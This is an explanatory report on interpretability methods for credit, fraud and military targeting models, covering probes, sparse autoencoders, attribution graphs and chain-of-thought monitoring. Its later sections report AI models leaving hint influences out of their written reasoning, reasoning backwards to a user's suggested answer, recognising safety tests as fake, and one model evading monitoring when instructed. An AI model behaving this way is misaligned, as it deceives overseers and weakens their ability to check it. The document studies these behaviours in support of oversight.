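Even when readable models are only slightly less accurate on average, the gap can be large on a particular bank's data. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven tables using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. On one table, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree reached 0.932, so the gap came mostly from the choice of readable model. On a third, XGBoost scored 0.638 and the tree 0.448.

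*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables of data. For yes-or-no predictions, it found no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a table did not reliably show which method would do best on it. A bank therefore has to try several methods. Those that search for the shortest possible model took much longer to train.

Defenders of opaque models can reply that even small gains matter at scale. For a lender with a million applications a year, one percentage point of accuracy is 10,000 decisions. An interviewee told Evite and colleagues that opaque models using unconventional data had helped a bank in Asia expand its credit-card base by 40%. The account does not show how a readable model would have done with the same data, a comparison that Rudin's milder proposal would require. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more willing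 than Rudin to let banks use less explainable models that perform better, provided there are safeguards.

### How a readable model can mislead

When two inputs carry the same information, an additive model can divide their effect between the curves in many ways. Suppose every past borrower's monthly repayment was exactly 2% of her total debt. One model might add one risk point for each £1,000 of debt and no points for repayments. Another might add three points for each £1,000 of debt and subtract two for each £20 of monthly repayments. Someone with £10,000 of debt and monthly repayments of £200 scores 10 on both.

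The second model's curve suggests, only by an accident of arithmetic, that higher repayments make a borrower safer. An unusual applicant with the same debt but repayments of £300 would score 10 on the first model and 0 on the second. Requiring repayments to count only against an applicant would rule out the second model, but the data alone would not. Real inputs rarely match this exactly, but *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can still show quite different curves. A reader who sees only one curve may mistake it for a fact about borrowers.

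An input itself may also be unreadable. The publishers of the European fraud data replaced 28 of the 30 inputs with mathematical mixtures, labelled V1 to V28, to protect cardholders' privacy. Fazel and colleagues can draw an exact curve for V17, but no fraud clerk could say what V17 means. The payment amount has a plain meaning, but by their figures the other columns predict about 91% of its variation, so its curve is hard to interpret separately. The external risk estimate in Chen and colleagues' model is a milder case of an unreadable input, because a loan officer can see how many points it adds but not why it is low.

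A model's length also affects how easily people can read it. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about five to nine items at once. A model with 23 curves exceeds that, even if each curve is simple. Chen and colleagues' software therefore highlights the four factors that contributed most. Like many SHAP charts, this shows only a selection, but here the officer can open the remaining curves and check the whole sum.

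### Images, signals and text

A scorecard for photographs would have to give points to pixels. If a tank moved ten pixels to the left, it would cover different pixels and get a different score. Sound and radar signals pose the same problem when a pattern arrives slightly later. A text scorecard that gives points to words cannot distinguish "the soldiers fired on the truck" from "the truck fired on the soldiers". *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive on tables, especially small ones, but says that decision trees cannot outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

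Rudin agrees that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision, and that short rules about pixels make no sense. She proposes making part of the network readable instead. In one design, the network compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These networks have been roughly as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. Users can see which parts the network matched, but they may not know why two parts count as alike, because the measure of similarity is learned.

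Concept bottleneck networks use words instead of sample images. The first stage scores the image on concepts that people have named in advance, and the second stage can use only those scores. Developers must choose the concepts and label them in the training images, which is expensive.

### A tank classifier with three concepts

Suppose the first stage of a military classifier scores three concepts from 0 to 1, and the second stage calculates

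$$\text{total}=3\times\text{tracks}+4\times\text{turret}+5\times\text{barrel}$$

The model labels the vehicle a tank if the total is at least 9. A drone image produces scores of 0.95 for tracks, 0.90 for a turret and 0.85 for a barrel. The total is 10.7, so the model labels the vehicle a tank.

The operator sees in the image that the "barrel" is the arm of an excavator. She sets that score to 0, the total falls to 6.45, and the label disappears. A heat map might also have highlighted the arm, but it would not have shown that the network had classified the arm as a barrel, or let her correct the mistake. She still doesn't know why the network made the mistake, so she cannot predict which other machines it would misidentify. If it reports a barrel under camouflage netting, she cannot tell whether it detected a faint outline or inferred a barrel because most turrets have one.

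The list of concepts may also be too short. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of vehicle. Five of them show the difficulty:

| Vehicle | Tracks | Turret | Barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BMP-2 troop carrier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
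| D7 bulldozer | Yes | No | No |
| ZIL-131 truck | No | No | No |

No rule based on three yes-or-no answers can separate the first three. If developers train both stages together to recognise tanks, the first stage can still improve the results by encoding other information in the exact scores. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the tanks in the training images stood mostly in the open and the anti-aircraft vehicles mostly near trees. The network might learn to score turrets at 0.99 in the open and 0.75 near trees. With tracks at 0.95 and a barrel at 0.60, the total is 9.81 in the open and 8.85 near trees. A tank parked near trees would therefore not be labelled a tank. The operator would see all three concepts correctly marked as present, with no sign that the trees had changed the result.

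Rounding every score to 0 or 1 stops this leak, but the anti-aircraft vehicle then also gets the label "tank". Adding concepts such as "four barrels" would help, if the operator can verify them. Verifying them is harder in radar images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists changes of pose, partial concealment, noise and jamming among the challenges. A tank's gun barrel is also narrower than MSTAR's one-foot resolution.

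Even a perfect list of visible parts leaves out facts an officer needs before a strike. An abandoned tank has the same tracks, turret and barrel as one about to fire.

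## Reading a network's internal activity and its written reasoning

Most networks in use have no concept bottleneck, so researchers look for concepts in the numbers the network already produces. An activation is the number that one unit produces for a given input, and anyone who runs the network on their own computer can record every activation. Raw activations are hard to read, partly because of superposition, so researchers interpret them with probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. Many language models also write out their reasoning in ordinary words. An analyst can read this far more quickly, but it may omit what determined the answer.

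### Testing for one concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations. Suppose a validator wants to know whether an image network registers hospital markings on roofs. She collects 1,000 drone images with a marking and 1,000 without, runs them through the network and records the activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$ of one layer. She then fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in

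$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1a_1+\dots+w_na_n+b)}}$$

so that $p$ is close to 1 for images with a marking and close to 0 for the others. The network itself does not change. Because the probe weighs many units together, it can detect a concept that no single unit represents, and it gives a score for that concept on every new image.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A lender's network might produce activations that reveal an applicant's sex, because her occupation and work history hint at it, without her sex affecting the risk score. To find out, the validator can remove the part of the activations that the probe reads:

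$$a'=a-\frac{w\cdot a}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The later layers then continue from $a'$, for which the probe gives every applicant the same output. If the risk scores of women shift relative to those of men, the network was using something that the probe had detected. But she may also have removed information about income. If the scores don't shift, the network may still hold information about gender elsewhere, in a form the probe missed.

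A probe covers one concept and leaves the rest of the computation unexplained. Someone also has to suspect that concept in advance. A validator who had never considered that a blank field on the application form might count against applicants would not train a probe to look for it. In their 2025 review of the field, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues therefore distinguish methods that test a hypothesis, such as probes, from methods that generate one.

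### Building a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder is a method for generating hypotheses. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations of the original network as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then to reconstruct the activations from that list. *Position* (2025) describes the two steps as

$$z=\text{encoder}(x),\qquad \hat{x}=\text{decoder}(z)$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $z$ for the longer list and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction. The entries of $z$ are called features. In a common version, training minimises

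$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises active features. Researchers don't specify which concepts the program should find. They name each feature afterwards, usually by collecting the texts or images that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. They often use a language model to do this naming.

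The second term makes the list readable but can also distort it. In the earlier example of two units that carry three concepts, a text with a city name and a date produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with one feature for cities and one for dates can set both to 1 and reconstruct the activations exactly. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. A single extra feature for "city name and date together" can reconstruct them equally well with a penalty of 0.1. If such texts are common, training may produce the combined feature, although the network represents the two concepts separately. An analyst who then looked up the feature for dates would miss every text that contains both a date and a city name.

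Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by steering, which means raising or lowering the feature's value, decoding the altered list of values and letting the network continue from the result. If raising a feature labelled "risk aversion" makes a language model choose safer investments, that is some evidence for the label.

The difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ remains unexplained, and it affects the model's predictions, which get worse when researchers replace the original activations with the reconstruction. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tried two ways of shrinking one persistent part of this error. A more careful search for features at run time reduced it very slightly, and using the features of earlier layers reduced it more.

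A dictionary can be incomplete and still be useful, so researchers have compared it with simpler tools on practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes, which the team found very effective and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly found that adding sparse autoencoders to a combination of other detection methods brought no consistent improvement.

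Both comparisons favour probes in that the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. *Position* argues that sparse autoencoders should be used to discover unknown concepts, which is what a validator must do to find a shortcut she does not suspect. The argument is reasonable but has limited support so far. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tested them on accidental patterns and poor-quality data. They looked promising at first, but the paper found that simple methods did about as well.

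### Dictionaries of financial concepts

Only a few published studies apply these methods to finance. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to language models for trading, judging the sentiment of financial texts, and detecting bias and false statements. Other researchers have studied how GPT-2, an early language model, might help monitor compliance with regulations. Others have predicted earnings surprises from company documents.

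*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive of these experiments. The researchers used Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, and a ready-made dictionary of 131,072 features. Many of the features concerned matters such as cooking or sport, so the researchers had a language model write texts on 46 economic topics and kept the 7,278 features that responded most strongly and selectively to one of those topics.

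In one experiment, the model chose between two projects with the same risk but different values. The more valuable project is the right choice however much an investor dislikes risk. When the researchers raised the feature for risk aversion, the model kept choosing the better project at every strength they tried. When they gave it written instructions to be more and more risk-averse, it eventually switched to the worse one. Using the dictionary, they found that the instructions had changed many unrelated concepts and weakened those related to capital budgeting. A bank that controls a language model through written instructions could cause similar side effects without knowing it.

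The researchers also corrected a forecast. Given news from the 2008 financial crisis, the model predicted that the interest rate on three-month US Trebury bills would rise, while professional forecasters expected a fall. Its explanation was that investors were fleeing to safety, and it left out the central bank's rate cuts. The researchers then strengthened a feature associated with quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. The model now predicted a fall, and its explanation included the central bank, which shows that the feature influences the forecast. However, the researchers knew what had happened in 2008, and a bank adjusting features during the next crisis would not know the outcome.

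Readable features also worked well for forecasting returns. In a test on company news, a portfolio based on the labelled features had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for a portfolio based on the model's ordinary internal numbers. Historical tests of trading strategies often look better than live results, but nothing in this comparison suggests that readability reduced accuracy.

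A second study is mainly a warning. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, trained a network on about 21 years of daily data for large American companies. They tested whether a sparse autoencoder could recover the market's state (rising, falling or moving sideways) from the network's activations. An earlier version of the work reported a perfect F1 score of 1.00, but three of the network's inputs overlapped with the definition of these states, and training had explicitly rewarded the network for classifying them.

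| Source of the features or inputs | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Original network, before the controls | 1.00 |
| Network without the overlapping inputs and the extra training | 0.398 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.364 |
| Simple statistical model of the raw inputs | 0.435 |

With the controls in place, the trained network's features did no better than a simple model that ignored the network. Neither flaw alone pushed the score much above 0.40, and the perfect result required both. The original findings had passed the usual checks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work on language models in which automated measures of interpretability failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones. A validator who receives a well-labelled dictionary should therefore ask for the same analysis of an untrained network, as Adebayo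 and colleagues scrambled networks to test heat maps. Roy and colleagues found, however, a small group of features that survived the controls and rose and fell with outside indicators of financial stress.

Defence is even less well covered. There appears to be no public account of anyone applying probes, dictionaries or attribution graphs to a targeting system in service, though armed forces or their contractors may have done so in secret.

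### Tracing an answer from input to output

A dictionary lists the concepts active at one point in a network but does not show how they produce an answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on a single input, with lines showing how they affect each other and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

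They first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to predict the output of the network's units from their input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's features can therefore replace those units. Training again penalizes both errors and active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each fragment of text.

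For a given prompt, the program then calculates how much each feature contributed to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the strength of the connection. Suppose a feature that promotes the answer "Austin" receives 1.2 from a feature for Texas, 0.6 from one for capitals and 0.3 from one for Dallas. Another 0.4 comes from an error node, which stands for everything the transcoder failed to reproduce. The total is 2.5, of which 16% is unexplained.

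Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The program deletes the weaker parts, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and a researcher manually groups those with similar meanings.

The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers test it on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer,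 although the direct link also contributed.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trained researcher could sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, but needed more time for tests. If the failures take as long as the successes, each satisfying account takes four to eight hours before testing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that even prompts of only tens of words take a few hours of human effort.

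An inquiry into one strike could spend this long, and so could a bank with 30 days to explain a loan refusal. Maven, however, can reportedly produce 1,000 recommendations an hour. Even if every recommendation came from a short prompt and took two hours to analyze, 2,000 trained analysts would have to work at once to keep up. Better tools may have cut the time since 2025. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents a way to group features automatically, but it still describes manual analysis as the bottleneck and demonstrates the method on only two examples, both about capital cities.

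Explanations in the successful quarter are also incomplete. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's average error was 21.7% relative to the size of the signal it had to reproduce. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the stand-in alone chose the same next fragment of text as the original about half the time. That test left out the easiest prompts, on which agreement would probably have been higher. Neither figure measures how much of a particular explanation is missing, because a small error can affect the step that decided the answer.

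Language models use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier words to the current one. By design, the graphs show what information moved but not why the model selected it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". Their method would show that the model wrote "Sally" because that name occurred earlier, but not that the model picked out the name because it had followed "Aunt" before. In a long intelligence file, the corresponding question might be why one of forty reports influenced the summary and the others did not.

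The stand-in can also reach the right answer through different steps than the original model. In one example about the capital of Denmark, features for the city and the country reinforced each other across several layers in one kind of transcoder. The version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer merged these steps into features at the first layer. This makes the graph shorter and easier to read, but the original model may use the longer chain. When the researchers altered features in both the stand-in and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later and increasingly different after that.

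Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that each graph covers a single case. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. A graph of one loan refusal would likewise reveal little about how the model would assess the next applicant. Other groups have reproduced many of the original findings on small open-weight models, and they too found graphs in which error nodes blocked the important paths.

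In a safety audit, the method is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Lindsey and colleagues think it would very likely miss the computation that mattered for safety, and they would treat an audit that found nothing as only slight evidence that the model was safe.

### Reading words a model has not written

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a much faster way to inspect a language model. Gurnee and others (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate which words a set of activations tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, and average that effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers $J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. For new activations $h_\ell$, the program computes

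$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

where norm rescales the numbers and $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for words. The output is a ranked list of words that an analyst can read immediately. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of effects.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the text. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation patterns for soccer and rugby, the model answered "rugby".

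These patterns make up only a small part of the activity. When the researchers split the model's internal representations of various concepts into a part that the lens can express and a remainder, the expressible part accounted for about 6% to 7% of the variation. But when they swapped that part for the same part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore captures the part that most affects the model's answers when it reports on a concept.

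A model can also act on information without making it reportable. When asked for the next word of a passage that required an adjective, the model gave one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when the model was asked what part of speech came next. Similarly, a model summarising a file on a suspected fighter could rely on his neighbourhood without any related word appearing in the lens. The lens also handles only concepts that correspond to a single fragment of text, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable.

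The lens could still help people who test models. In some safety evaluations, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Suppressing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour. A validator who saw such words would have reason to doubt that good test results would hold in real use. The experiments used Anthropic's own models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

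### How far to trust the chain of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. An analyst can read a page of it in a few minutes without special tools. It can influence the answer, because the model processes its earlier words as it writes new ones. But each new word also depends on a large internal computation, and the chain of thought may omit parts of that computation that affected the answer.

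Arithmetic offers a harmless example of the gap between a model's internal activity and its written reasoning. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. It had learned how people explain addition from human texts, and had learned to add separately. The model gave that explanation after it had answered. On a harder problem, the working it wrote while solving it was also misleading. The model had to calculate a cosine that it could not easily work out, and the user had suggested an answer. The attribution graph showed the model working backwards from that suggestion to find intermediate steps that would lead to it.

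In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out an influence on their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. These rates may be higher or lower for newer models.

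The design transfers easily to a bank. Suppose a language model reviews suspicious payments, and each file contains a note with a colleague's first impression. If the note changes 100 decisions and the model behaves like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its reasoning will mention the note in about 25 of them. In the other 75, a clerk would read plausible reasons about amounts and locations. The clerk can detect the note's influence by deleting it and running the file again, the same kind of test auditors use on other opaque models.

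Chen, Didisheim and colleagues found a related problem in financial forecasting. The concepts that contributed to Gemma's forecasts internally differed sharply from the explanations it gave for those forecasts. The researchers' measure of internal contributions is also imperfect, because it depends on the labels in their dictionary.

Written reasoning can still provide useful evidence. If a model writes that it marked a building because of a vehicle that left the week before, an officer can check the date and has good grounds to reject the recommendation if the reason is wrong. The absence of a bad reason is much weaker evidence, since a person's ethnicity may affect the model's output even if its chain of thought never mentions it.

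Developers call a model monitorable if a person or another program can detect what it is doing from its reasoning. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described such monitoring as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI systems, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as substantial and present across most output lengths.

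OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to do so in tests. The company also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, so a model can become better behaved and harder to oversee at the same time. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

The reasons for the decline are not entirely clear. OpenAI mentions that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast, a trade publication, reports a score of 60.9% for this control, up from 16.1% for Sol. Forkast also blames a design called recurrent depth, which generally means that a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. The model can then do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's overview does not mention recurrent depth as an explanation.

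OpenAI is reportedly one of Maven's suppliers, but whether Maven uses Astra is not public. An armed force that relied on written reasoning as a safeguard would need to remeasure that reasoning's monitorability whenever the model changed.

### What an outside auditor cannot do

An auditor who can only send questions to a model and receive answers has no access to its activations. The table compares what each method needs.

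| Method | Access the auditor needs | Possible with questions and answers only? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for a very large collection of inputs | No |
| Attribution graph | Weights, activations and a trained transcoder | No |
| Jacobian lens | Weights and activations | No |
| Causal test of any of these | Ability to change activations during a run | No |
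| Chain of thought | The complete, unedited reasoning | Only if the vendor supplies it |
| Changing the inputs | Permission to run many queries | Yes |

Outsiders can do all of this for open-weight models if they have enough computing power. Users of Neuronpedia, a public website, had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs of small models by 2025. Training the tools costs more for larger models, and Ameisen and colleagues warn of a significant initial investment. What an auditor learns from a public model also may not hold for a version that a bank or an arms manufacturer has trained further on its own data.

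A vendor of a closed model can run tests for an auditor. The auditor might send the vendor 2,000 labelled loan files and receive a probe's accuracy. She would have to trust that the vendor ran the test correctly and on the same version that the bank uses. She also could not follow up an odd result by examining other layers or suppressing a feature unless the vendor agreed to each new test. Some vendors show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, and this summary is a second text that may differ from what the model computed. A bank that rents a model through the internet has no more access than an outside auditor, and can pass little information on to its supervisor.

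An auditor would need more than the weights to examine a classified system. To train a probe for hospital markings, the auditor needs drone images like those the system receives, and these are usually secret too. A dictionary built from public photographs or texts might have no feature for a particular radar signature or an enemy unit's radio habits. Researchers also name features by looking at the inputs that activate them, so an auditor without clearance to see those inputs could not check the names.

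A government can clear an auditor to work inside a secure facility, but she usually could not publish her data, and other researchers could not repeat her analysis. These limits matter for methods this new, since researchers overturned the perfect score for market states only by repeating the work with stricter controls.

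## Explanations and checks that run inside the time limit

An attribution graph takes a trained researcher hours, while a card company has about 50 milliseconds to score a payment. *Explainable AI in Big Data Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the same gap for explanations generally, with fraud systems having to answer within milliseconds and many explanation methods taking seconds or minutes. Engineers can narrow the gap by using methods that need less computation. They can also skip the explanation and check only whether an output should be trusted, which is usually much faster.

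### The cost of one explanation

An exact SHAP calculation needs a prediction for every group of inputs. Thirty inputs form $2^{30}$ groups, or about 1.07 billion. At one millisecond per prediction, a single explanation would take about 12 days. A thousand computers sharing the work would still need 18 minutes, and each extra input doubles the time.

Most programs therefore use a random sample of the groups. The error of a simple random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so halving the error takes four times as many predictions. *FastSHAP* (2021) tested several sampling schemes on tables with 12 to 96 inputs. The schemes needed between 200 and 2,000 predictions to match the accuracy of the paper's faster method. If each prediction takes a millisecond, even 200 in a row would take four times as long as a card payment allows, though a computer can run many at once.

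*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package, cites experiments in which choosing the sampled groups more carefully achieved standard accuracy with 5% to 50% as many groups. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports that also fitting a tree-based model to the sampled predictions can reduce the error by several orders of magnitude if that model imitates the network well.

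A plain gradient takes far less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad repeat these passes many times. *FastSHAP* also timed several methods on one graphics processor, using 1,000 images from each of two collections. The table gives the average time per image.

| Method | Time per image | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
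| FastSHAP | About 2.4 milliseconds | 2.4 to 11.6 hours |
| Grad-CAM | 18 to 23 milliseconds | None |
| Integrated gradients | 55 milliseconds | None |
| SmoothGrad | 60 to 63 milliseconds | None |
| KernelSHAP (sampling) | 27 to 65 seconds | None |

A crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile could get a gradient map in time but might not get a sampled SHAP explanation. The two measure different things, so the map does not approximate the SHAP scores.

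Models built from decision trees largely avoid this problem. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced an exact method called TreeSHAP. Instead of running the groups of inputs one by one, it calculates what share of all the groups reaches each end point of a tree. The number of steps grows with the number of trees times the end points per tree times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 64 end points each and a depth of 6, that is on the order of 230,000 steps, regardless of how many inputs the table has.

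Later versions are faster still. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, explained a tree model's output for 472,432 online payments in 12 seconds on an ordinary processor. They estimate that the standard SHAP software would take 10 days. Their program averages about 25 microseconds per payment, although it reaches that speed by processing the payments together. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, cut the time per case for a model of 1,000 large trees from 7.8 to 1.3 milliseconds, and their method is now part of XGBoost. They caution that the most widely used kind of tree explanation can differ between two trees that always give the same output.

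No comparable shortcut exists for neural networks in general. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, a program that sorts the groups of inputs into batches and calculates the least and the most that an input could contribute in each batch. It then splits the batches to tighten these bounds. A bank could stop the program early and know, say, that the true score for debt lies between 0.19 and 0.26 and that the score for late payments is at most 0.18, so debt ranks higher. The time needed to calculate exact scores can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

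Fast approximations are also hard to judge without exact scores to compare them with. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) applied two SHAP programs to the same fraud-detection network, one designed for neural networks and one that works with any model. On 200 cases, their rankings of the inputs had a correlation of only 0.49. At least one program's rankings must have been far from correct, but the comparison cannot show which.

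### Training a network to predict the explanation

FastSHAP moves most of the cost to an earlier date. Engineers train a second network, the explainer, which reads a case and outputs all the scores $\phi_i$ at once. During training, the program picks a random case and a random group $S$ of its inputs, then adjusts the explainer to reduce

$$\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

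Here $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the prediction when none are. The scores of a group should therefore add up to the change that the group causes.

In the earlier example of a lender's network, debt alone raised the predicted risk by 0.10, late payments alone by 0.05, and both together by 0.40. The scores for debt and late payments must add up to 0.40, so they cannot also equal 0.10 and 0.05. The total squared error is smallest when debt scores 0.225 and late payments 0.175, which are exactly the Shapley scores. The program does not need correct explanations to learn from, because it approaches them by reducing such errors over many cases.

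On one of the image collections, training the explainer took as long as explaining about 1,500 images by sampling. A card company would pass that number within minutes, but it must retrain the explainer whenever it changes the fraud model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) therefore predicts that learned explainers will be worthwhile mainly for companies that need many explanations from an unchanged model. Training can also be unstable and slow. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), FastSHAP was unstable on a language model and took three days on a powerful graphics processor to converge.

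A learned explainer makes mistakes that, unlike sampling errors, do not shrink with extra time. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example in which a language model had classed a restaurant review as negative. The explainer missed the phrase "not amazing" and picked out "Better than" instead. The paper's method estimates which explanations are likely to be poor, for example by training several explainers from different random starts and finding the cases on which they disagree. It then improves those explanations with slower sampling. This takes less computation on average than sampling every case, but the doubtful cases still take longest, and a fraud system may have to decide them without an explanation.

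Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, built a money-laundering monitor for instant payments, which EU law requires banks to complete within ten seconds. He allowed his system 200 milliseconds per payment. Explaining an alert by repeatedly altering the input took 575.6 milliseconds, while a learned explainer took 2.38. He could not establish how accurate the fast explanations were, because the typical alert involved only one connection between accounts that an explanation could identify as the reason, so any two explanations would agree. The data were simulated, so the speeds are more informative than the detection rates.

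Abolfadl's system explains only payments that raise an alert, which were 98 of the 2,000 in his speed test. *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) also reserves SHAP for suspicious payments to keep the delay under 50 milliseconds. Explaining only these payments saves computing power, but it produces no explanation for fraud that the system misses.

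### Checking whether to trust an output

A run-time check is an automatic test that can pass, stop or refer a decision while the system operates. The cheapest uses the network's own confidence. A classifier usually turns its final scores $z$ into percentages with

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is normally 1. If "tank" scores 4 and "truck" scores 1, the network reports 95% confidence in "tank". But large networks are often overconfident, and images with such scores might really show tanks only 82% of the time. Engineers can correct this by choosing a larger $T$ on labelled images held back from training. With $T=2$, the same scores give 82%. Confidence is calibrated when, among all outputs with a stated confidence of 82%, about 82% are correct.

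This correction takes almost no time, but calibration alone does not make a model useful. In Abolfadl's simulation, 0.19% of payments were criminal. A program that gave every payment a risk of 0.19% would be perfectly calibrated but would not catch any criminals. Calibration can also hold on average but fail for a particular group of cases. A network might be right 90% of the time in summer and 60% in winter, and still be well calibrated over the year.

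A bank can check a network's estimate by comparing it with those of other networks. If five networks estimate a payment's risk at between 0.10 and 0.14, the bank can act on the average, but if the estimates run from 0.05 to 0.70, it has reason to refer the case. This takes five times the computing power, though little extra time if the networks run in parallel. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same data may have learned the same shortcut. Kumar and colleagues found that share-price networks made more similar predictions during the financial crisis than in calm markets, so this check might have raised fewer alarms just as conditions became unusual.

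Other checks look for unfamiliar inputs. An engineer can record the mean $\mu_k$ and typical spread $\sigma_k$ of each activation on familiar cases, then calculate for a new case

$$d^2=\sum_k\left(\frac{a_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Suppose two activations have means of 2 and 5 and spreads of 0.5 and 1. A new image produces 3.5 and 4, which are 3 spreads and 1 spread from their means, so $d^2$ is 9 + 1 = 10. If the activations are independent and follow a bell curve, 1% of familiar images have a $d^2$ above 9.21, so the program refers this one. The *Dual-Path* design compresses each payment, tries to reconstruct it, and treats a large error as a sign that the payment is unusual.

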